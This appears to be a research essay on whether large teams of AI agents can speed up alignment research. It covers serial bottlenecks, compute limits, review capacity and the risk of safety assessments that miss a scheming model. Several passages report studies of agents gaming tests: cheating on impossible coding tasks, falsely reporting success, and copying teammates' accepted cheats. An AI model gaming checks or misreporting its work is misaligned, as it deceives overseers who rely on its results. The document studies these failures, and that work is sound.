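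Ann and colleagues suggest sharing scores, short descriptions of methods or reasons for failure instead of complete solutions, but they did not test this. Their models were also fairly old, and the measured advantage of mixed teams depended heavily on one problem.

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that combines shared findings with different roles. A leader agent gives each researcher its own research orientation, background knowledge and set of procedures, but every researcher works on the whole problem. When the leader passes on a finding, it includes the conditions under which the finding held. It can send an unsolved problem to only one extra researcher, so that a single confusing failure doesn't occupy the entire team.

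Zhou and colleagues compared three teams of four agents on four programming problems, which involved making small programs for graphics processors run faster. They used two OpenAI models. One team worked independently, one shared its findings, and one shared findings and had specialised roles. One model failed on one problem in all three arrangements, which left seven comparisons.

Sharing alone produced a faster program than independent work in five of the seven, but its programs were 13% and 31% slower in the other two. Sharing with roles produced the fastest program in all seven, taking 2% to 28% less time to run than the programs from independent work. This supports giving agents different approaches as well as access to each other's results.

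However, Zhou and colleagues did not test a team with roles but no sharing, so the roles alone may have produced the whole gain. They also did not repeat the runs, equalise the computing power or try other team sizes. They warn that sharing can make proposals more alike and spread ways of cheating the scoring.

A laboratory could estimate how much copies of its model duplicate one another's ideas before paying for thousands of them. It could ask a few copies to propose methods for many scored problems, and compare each result with other models' or people's results on the same problem. Without that comparison, a problem that is hard for everyone would look like a blind spot of one model. If the copies tend to do well or badly on the same problems, their correlation is high. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of five or fewer agents to predict the variety of answers that 30 agents would give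 to simple questions, with an average error of about 12%. Models of research growth usually represent duplication with a single number, the parallel exponent, and a test like this would provide some evidence for its value.

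## Serial steps and limited computing power

Even if agents never repeat one another's ideas, they may still have to wait for an earlier step to finish. They also need processors for their experiments, and every laboratory has a limited number.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a project, and several workers can share a fraction p of the work. The rest, 1 − p, is serial. With n workers, the serial part takes as long as before and the divisible part takes p/n:

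elapsed time = (1 − p) + p/n

Since one worker needs one unit of time, the speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 80% of the work can be divided among workers, ten workers need 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, which is a speed-up of 3.6. Even unlimited workers can't achieve a speed-up of more than 5, because the other 20% of the work can't be divided. In the first section's example, which had the same shares, coordination reduced the speed-up from ten agents to 2.5.

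| Divisible share | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

A team of a thousand therefore finishes much sooner than a team of a hundred only if almost all of the work is divisible.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who doubted that machines with many processors would be worth building. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) noted that about 40% of the instructions in typical programs managed data and appeared to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the limit for parallel machines at five to seven times the speed of one processor. He concluded that effort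 spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing sped up by nearly as much.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that people with a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. He tested three programs with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Under Amdahl's formula, their maximum speed-up on 1,024 processors is roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson increased the problem sizes with the number of processors and reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, compared with the time one processor would have needed for the larger problems.

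The two figures are consistent because Gustafson's describes how much more a machine can do in the same time, while Amdahl's describes how much sooner it can finish the same job. A laboratory with ten times as many agents might test ten times as many training methods in a week. But if it needs one particular result before it releases a model, Amdahl's formula is the relevant one.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that showed this pattern on a task that involved training a small language model. Two processors cut the time per experiment by a factor of 1.52, and four cut it by a factor of 2.18. The gain was less than proportional because the agents' reasoning about each experiment took as long as before. Both figures fit Amdahl's formula with p at about 0.7, which would cap the speedup at a factor between 3 and 4.

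Better organisation can raise the share of research that can be done in parallel. Philip Trammell, in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, counts agent teams as a technology for doing this, although he expects parallel research to have a limit.

### Thinking time and waiting time

Faster agents shorten some serial steps. An agent must read a paper before designing an experiment based on it, and write the code before running the experiment, but it reads and writes far more quickly than a person. The agent's speed does not shorten a training run, which is a long series of small updates, each calculated from the model that the previous update produced. Extra processors can speed up each update to some extent.

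Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Athanor* how much of a project such waiting can take up. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight processors, had 104 hours to turn a raw language model with four billion parameters into a general assistant. Their assistant scored 67.3 on the main tests, compared with 66.5 for the one released by the model's developer.

The agents spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. Their median turn lasted 4 seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a typical reinforcement learning run took 1.6 hours. Reasoning and running tools together took about 9% of the time, so even if the agents had done both instantly, they would have finished the same jobs only about 1.1 times as fast.

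The jobs also had to be done in order. The agents first trained the model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning, then averaged several versions of the model, and finally trained it on its own best answers. Each stage after the first started with models from the previous stage, so a larger team could have tried more variants of each stage but could not have run all four at once.

An invented example shows how speed and numbers combine. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days. Of these, 40 are thinking that must happen in order, 40 are work that a team can share, and 20 are training runs that depend on one another. Ignoring coordination:

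| Who does the work | Thinking | Shared work | Training runs | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten people | 40 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 1.6 |
| One agent, 20 times as fast | 2 | 2 | 20 | 24 | 4.2 |
| Ten such agents | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 22.2 | 4.5 |
| Ten such agents, runs half as long | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 12.2 | 8.2 |

Replacing the person with one fast agent saves 76 days, and adding nine more agents saves less than two more days. After that, only shorter training runs save much more time.

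A laboratory can sometimes avoid waiting by running experiments before it knows whether it will need them. Suppose a study has three steps, and each gives a yes or no that determines the next experiment. Doing the steps in order takes three experiments. A team could instead run all seven possible experiments at once (one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third) and finish in the time of one. But a study with ten steps would need 1,023 experiments if done this way. The approach also fails when an experiment gives a result that nobody planned for, or when the next experiment needs the model that the last one trained.

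### Soares's argument about serial work

Some alignment research involves few experiments, such as work on what it means for a mind to have a goal or when a system would let people correct it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for this kind of theory, has argued that such conceptual work is largely serial and that it limits progress on alignment as a whole.

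His reason is that fields often grow up around concepts that are slightly wrong. Researchers have to build on those concepts for years before someone trained in them can see the mistake and replace them. He thinks, for example, that Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each required one person to spend years rethinking the subject. By contrast, he expects that many people could share the work of observing how existing models behave.

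Soares illustrates this with a project of 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. Four people can work on these four pieces at the same time, so a large enough team would finish the project in 25 years, 40 times as fast as one person. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the limit, and the total serial work can be several times larger than that chain. Using that total, a tenth of the project, in Amdahl's formula would give too low a limit, a speed-up of 10.

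In this example, if dangerous AI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer is a disaster, even if it also completes all 900 years of divisible work.

Soares also observed in 2023 that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. He thought each new researcher capable of leading the field set off in a new direction. If each direction takes 30 years, pursuing a hundred at once would still take 30 years. He named five such researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and saw little sign that any of them sped up the others. Assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such person about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get leading researchers to pursue one direction together, and all had failed.

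**Many attempts.** Readers of his essay objected that some directions will succeed sooner than others, so adding researchers makes an early success more likely. How much this helps depends on how much completion times vary. Suppose a project takes 30 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding each month, however long it has already run. The first of n independent projects then succeeds after 30/n years on average, the same as if n researchers could finish a single project n times as fast. But this model allows a deep theory to be complete after a month. If every project instead takes at least 10 years, plus an additional time that averages 20 years and varies in the same way, the first success takes 10 + 20/n years on average.

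| Independent projects | Every project takes 30 years | No minimum time | Minimum of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 10.2 years |

Soares accepts that extra directions help somewhat for this reason. Nobody knows how long the shortest workable path is, and this remains in dispute. Some readers also thought that most directions fail. If so, trying more of them helps mainly by raising the chance of finding any solution.

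Others replied that theorists can share more of their work than Soares suggests. Experts can explain unfamiliar mathematics to them, and assistants can find sources and take over routine tasks. Newcomers can also read why earlier approaches failed and start closer to a solution. Researchers working in parallel can therefore shorten the serial work left for the next generation.

Neither side had measurements. Soares relied on his impression of a few researchers and on famous theories that fit his description, and the replies rest mostly on simple models. The replies show that his 30-year example is too pessimistic, because it leaves out all variation, but not that conceptual work is quick, because no number of attempts can get the work done in less than its minimum time.

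The debate was also about human researchers, and some of the reasons their efforts don't add up may not apply to AI agents. Human theorists pursue different directions partly because they have different intuitions. Copies of one model have similar intuitions, and a laboratory can instruct all of them to develop the same theory. The disadvantage is that a hundred copies may explore only a few independent directions.

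Agents could also think faster. If one of Soares's 25-year pieces consisted entirely of thinking, an agent 30 times as fast as a person would finish it in ten months. For conceptual work, each agent's speed may therefore matter more than the number of agents, if agents can do such work well. That is hard to establish for a fuzzy task.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The best evidence that a large team can make quick progress on hard theory comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. The agents proved that a fluid that starts flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it.

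OpenAI began on 1 September 2026, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. It gave groups of agents every Millennium problem that was still open, along with several other problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

Nearly 100 agents solved an easier related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

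The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need 41 years to write that much. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

This is strong evidence that deep theory doesn't always take years, but several features of the case limit what it implies for alignment.

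The most important difference is that a computer can check a proof, but no program can check whether a definition of honesty captures what people mean by it. The agents could run code as they worked, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. Mathematicians had also stated the problem exactly before the agents started, whereas Soares's argument is about finding the right concepts.

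People also made some of the key decisions. OpenAI's researchers decided that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising problem and assigned agents to it. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used the coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents. So the case doesn't show that 10,000 agents can coordinate such a project on their own.

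OpenAI also did not report a run with a single agent or a smaller team for comparison. The 41 years are not an estimate of how long one agent would have taken, since many of the 10,000 agents may have followed dead ends or repeated each other's work. In Zarov and colleagues' comparison on smaller tasks, nine agents were only about three times as fast as one agent that wrote as much.

The model was also new and more capable than any OpenAI had released, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the project, so part of the success must be due to the model's ability rather than the size of the team.

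Finally, even this project had a serial step. The researchers concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of the earlier result on fluids without viscosity, and the agents started from that result. Putting more agents on Navier–Stokes from the beginning might have saved time, but they would not have had that result to build on.

### More agents on the same processors

Proving theorems needs a lot of computing power to run the agents, but few experiments. Most alignment research needs computing power for both agents and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour as one possible bottleneck, and computing power for experiments, for running agents and for training new models as three others. A laboratory with a fixed number of processors has to divide them among these three uses.

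Suppose a laboratory has 100 processors. One processor can run ten agents, and an experiment occupies one processor for ten hours.

| Agents | Processors left for experiments | Experiments per day | Per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 238 | 23.8 |
| 100 | 90 | 216 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 50 | 120 | 0.24 |
| 900 | 10 | 24 | 0.03 |

Ten agents may be too few to prepare 238 useful experiments a day, so adding some agents probably helps. But with 500 agents, the laboratory runs half as many experiments as with ten, and each agent waits about four days to run one. The larger team learns more only if its experiments are, on average, more than twice as informative.

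If the laboratory rents processors instead, experiments still cost more than the agents. In the Athanor project, the agents cost $1,074, while the processors for their jobs cost about $10,800. Per hour of agent time, that is about $2.60 for the agent and $26 for the processors.

Those processors ran jobs 93% of the time and sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. More agents on the same processors could therefore have run few extra experiments, though they might have chosen better ones.

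Poor organisation can also contribute to a shortage of processors. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran more than a thousand agents at once to search for faster programs for graphics processors. Early on, about five requests were waiting for each processor, yet the processors were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent reserved a processor while it was still preparing its code.

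After the team changed this and made several other improvements, the same processors tested 3.6 times as many programs per hour. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, rather than the number of agents, limits such a search. This is plausible, but they never tested it by varying the number of agents.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

A team that can't run more experiments may be able to choose better ones. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents could save this way. They gave agents research questions to answer on simulated processors, which replayed the results of real training runs at their original speed.

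In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine training algorithms to adopt. The first half hour was enough to rule out eight of them, so a careful researcher could have finished in 4 hours. Opus took 19 hours because it finished all 50 training runs. It kept its processors busy 93% of the time, and its answer was correct. Opus's tokens cost about $2, and the processor time would have cost about $520.

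Across nine tasks, agents built on eight models used only 52% of their processor time for work needed to reach the answer. Another 22% went to unnecessary work, and the processors were idle for the rest. Telling the agents to keep every processor busy increased the share of unnecessary work.

Pakhomov and colleagues had each agent plan first by writing down which runs the question required and which early results would make other runs unnecessary. A program then started and stopped the runs according to this plan. This removed more than 80% of the extra time across five models. The researchers had selected tasks on which agents wasted time, so the savings on typical research may be smaller.

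*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that poor experimental design held agents back. When agents repeated eight research projects on much faster processors, the average score an automated reviewer gave their papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. These scores are a rough guide, because the study also found that automated reviewers are too generous to papers by agents.

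These results show that better thinking can save computing power, but not how far this can go. Economists describe the trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, σ is roughly the percentage by which companies increase the computing power they use per researcher. A common formula for the combined research effort is:

effort = (γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

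K is computing power for research, L is research labour, and γ is the weight given to computing power. The table shows how much effort grows as L increases from 1, with γ set to 0.5 and K fixed at 1.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

Labour can largely replace computing power if σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is above 1. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and fixed computing power caps research effort. In this example, where σ is 0.5, having a thousand times as many researchers only doubles what they achieve.

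Sceptics of very fast AI progress have often taken estimates of this trade-off from the wider economy. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* treats these estimates as only weak evidence about AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) instead estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite results.

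When they measured research computing directly, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. When they instead divided research computing by the amount needed to train a leading model, to count near-frontier experiments, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

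The same history can support both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher. That implies a σ of 2, because 100 is 10². But if training a leading model now also takes 100 times as much computing power, each researcher can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. In that case, companies did not replace any experiments with labour despite the higher relative cost, which implies a σ of zero.

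The data cannot show which measure is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They also had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated the price of computing. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line.

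*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with fewer researchers and much less time, but the same total computing power. The argument is that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This inference is weaker than it looks. If a company has too few researchers to keep its processors busy, adding more would put the idle ones to use. But once the processors are all running well-chosen experiments, adding the same number of researchers again may help little.

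Adding automated researchers will speed up alignment research more if results from small models also hold for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from a model that takes a thousandth of the computing power to train, they can run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one would take at full scale. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic reports that one of Chen and colleagues' methods stayed effective on a model 4.5 times as large, but the method that Wen and colleagues tried on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 gave no clear improvement. As long as a laboratory has to repeat its tests on its largest models, its automated researchers will have to take turns running them.

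## Checking what the agents produce

After an experiment has run, someone must decide whether to believe the result. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 50 results a week, but its reviewers can judge only five. After ten weeks, 450 results are waiting, which would take the reviewers another 90 weeks to judge. Even if the agents produced 500 results a week, the reviewers could still accept no more than five.

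Extra agents can still help by improving the choice of the five results that reviewers read each week. Suppose that one result in ten is sound and that the reviewers never make mistakes. If they pick results at random, they find one sound result every two weeks on average. An automated screen could improve on this by first discarding most of the unsound results. The table compares two screens that both pass 80% of sound results. The weak screen also passes 20% of unsound results, and the strong one passes 2%.

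| Results per week | Sound results accepted per week, no screen | Weak screen | Strong screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |

With the weak screen, producing more than about 20 results a week doesn't increase the number of sound results, because the results that pass already fill the reviewers' time. A team producing 50 a week would get 2.6 times as many sound results by switching to the strong screen, whereas using ten times as many agents wouldn't increase the number at all.

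Researchers can use the score to screen agents' work on outcome-gradable tasks, though Wen and colleagues' agents found ways to exploit their scoring. A person or another model has to screen the work if the task is fuzzy.

### Human effort and novel decisions

Reviewing is only part of the human work that agents create. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot predict what the person wants. People must specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces an agent can handle. If each of these costs a fixed amount per decision, then:

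human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and specifying each of those takes one unit of human effort. People spend an average of 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much better one that catches most of its own mistakes. With either agent, a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Even with a perfect agent that nobody had to check, people would still spend an average of 0.30 units per decision specifying the novel ones, so improving the ordinary agent could reduce human effort by a factor of 2.8 at most.

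Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows directly from the assumptions. Those assumptions could fail in several ways. One general instruction may settle many decisions at once. Automatic tests can make checking take almost no effort. An agent that learned during a task what the person wanted would need fewer and fewer instructions, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to be wrong.

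The model is probably too pessimistic for scored alignment tasks, because people choose the problem and the score once, and agents can then run many experiments without needing a human decision for each one. The model is more plausible for fuzzy tasks, where studies would again queue for human attention. If every study needs ten hours of human attention and the staff have 100 hours a week, they can finish ten studies a week, however many agents they run.

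### What happened when programmers wrote more code

Software companies have already faced this problem. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company took ten months to reach the target. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to the AI tools and the rest to company-wide trends. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

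| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

As the number of pull requests tripled, the number that got a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but He and colleagues caution that these measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. That limitation matters more in alignment research, because programmers undo a change when something breaks, while a false finding that a model is honest may cause no visible trouble until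 the company relies on it.

Open-source projects also leave much AI-written code without human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that other AI agents do most of the reviews. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

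*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may come partly from a few prolific contributors who use AI.

A merged pull request is also not a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools, matching each with a similar developer from a year earlier. With every kind of tool combined, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%.

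Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* points out that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, which is the better figure to compare with 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort at the next stage. If human effort stayed the same, unlimited code would raise that stage's output by only 26%, using this elasticity and equal weights in the formula from the previous section.

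The study does not separate checking from other human work, such as deciding what customers want. Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because one release can contain many improvements. But the usage figures don't suggest that counting releases missed extra value. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not yet found them.

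### How convincing research could be wrong

Reviewers can run a program to see whether it works. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that much alignment research can't be tested this way. They conclude that a company could automate the research in good faith and still deploy a dangerous model.

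Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to establish that the next one is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. A model is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming and do not sabotage it, so the danger they describe comes from the agents' honest mistakes.

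**Fuzzy tasks.** Researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they must study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much these reveal about the powerful model. Such judgments can be systematically wrong, in which case a second opinion repeats the mistake. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it.

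Training on human approval discourages the mistakes that people notice but not the ones they overlook. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers may not expect, because a person would be unlikely to make them. For example, an agent might store a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could read the name and behave well. Reviewers rushing through a large volume of work are likely to miss more mistakes. Later, agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

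Current models make errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, so the claim that errors will become harder to catch is a prediction.

**Correlated evidence.** An assessment based on several studies can also be wrong even when no individual study is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models behave. If that assumption is false, the evidence from all ten may be unreliable.

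A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a laboratory initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Each study clears every model that is not scheming, but also mistakenly clears half of those that are. If ten independent studies clear the model, the probability that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case every study clears the model whether or not it is scheming. The probability of scheming is then still about 9% after ten studies clear the model, and about the same after a hundred.

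A large team of agents could make this problem worse, because it can add studies much faster than it can add independent assumptions. An assessment that cites a thousand studies may look far stronger than one that cites ten, even though the real risk is almost the same.

**Alignment research has no safe way to learn from mistakes.** Other sciences also rely on fuzzy judgments but correct many errors over time. Physicists, for example, gave up the aether after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the error.

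The argument shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is. The last premise is the easiest to dispute, since a company can learn from mistakes with models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe. These lessons carry over only if each generation of models resembles the one before. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, a new ability could invalidate many earlier results at once, for instance if a model learned to influence its own training.

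They see two possible remedies. A laboratory could train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't, but it would have no way to confirm this directly. It could also break a hard judgment into easier ones. In debate, for example, two agents argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one decisive point. Splitting a judgment this way works best when the parts combine by strict logic, but the parts of a safety assessment are uncertain and correlated.

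### A more hopeful view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made a more optimistic case a year earlier. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some tasks, researchers try to improve a number. In others, as in ordinary science, they can test ideas with experiments or formal methods such as proofs. He calls the rest conceptual research. General relativity doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, however original the thinking was, because experiments could test its predictions.

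Carlsmith argues that much alignment work resembles biology or physics, where people have a decent record of telling good research from bad. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn to evaluate automated work of that kind. Once agents can do such work, a laboratory could have them study how to supervise models, how to read their internal workings and how training carries over to new situations. The results could help people evaluate conceptual alignment research. He is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers will not itself require major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test.

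He also suggests that people could review automated research while it continues, and step in only when they find a problem. Results would then not have to wait for reviewers, just as a company does not wait for its auditors before making each payment. This should work well for small experiments that a laboratory can repeat. It is riskier when many later studies build on a result before anyone examines it, and it cannot replace a review before deployment.

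One objection to Carlsmith is that people cannot verify an agent's claim that nothing is missing, even though they can often verify an insight once an agent has offered it. Suppose two careful experiments measure how quickly the brain reabsorbs a chemical, one gives a figure ten times the other, and repeating them confirms both. One experiment may have measured something else, but a reviewer who never thinks of that possibility will find no error in either.

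Carlsmith replies that research into making models more capable has the same difficulty, so the difficulty is no reason to expect alignment research in particular to resist automation. That is a fair answer about which field is harder to automate, but it is less reassuring about safety. A company that overlooks a better way to train its model loses some performance and can try again, but the consequences of overlooking a flaw in a safety assessment could be irreversible. Carlsmith also thinks it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate.

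The two positions are closer than they look. Bowkis and colleagues also want to use experiments to improve supervision, and Carlsmith's argument also depends on that research improving supervision before agents can do the conceptual part. They differ mainly on how much can go wrong unnoticed before supervision improves.

### Experts judge two papers by agents

One direct way to test whether agents can do open-ended research is to have people who already know the problem well review their work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional credits for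 experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

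The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing agent never accepted a draft. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

So an AI reviewer may be useful as a screen even when the agent that wrote the paper cannot act on its advice. But the evidence is incomplete. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

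*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found evidence that some AI reviewers are too generous. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave five papers by agents favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them not good enough for a main conference and rated their novelty low. Nobody compared these ratings with human decisions, so they are weak evidence of how good the papers were.

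Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an agent had written the submissions. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar failures, but companies have released stronger models since. The sample was small because each review took days of work by an expert on the exact question. The same need for expert review could also limit the plan to add many automated researchers.

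### Can agents check one another?

When human attention is scarce, agents can do the checking, since they read quickly and a laboratory can add as many as it likes. But copies of one model share blind spots, and two other problems have appeared in experiments with teams, even when the reviewer is good at spotting errors.

Bad behaviour can spread through the records that agents share. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid instructed them to report any task they could not complete and not to write code specially to pass the test.

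Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The instructions explain part of the difference between teams and agents working alone, because teams were also told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Adding only that statement to the instructions for agents working alone led 30 of 68 to cheat. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

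Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, so catching an error is not enough if other agents can copy it.

Warnings helped when they came early. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 12 after one warning from an honest agent and 2 after two warnings. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

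These results come mostly from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks also could not be passed honestly, which is unusual. But alignment agents can face a similar situation when a benchmark contains errors or when no method they try raises the score.

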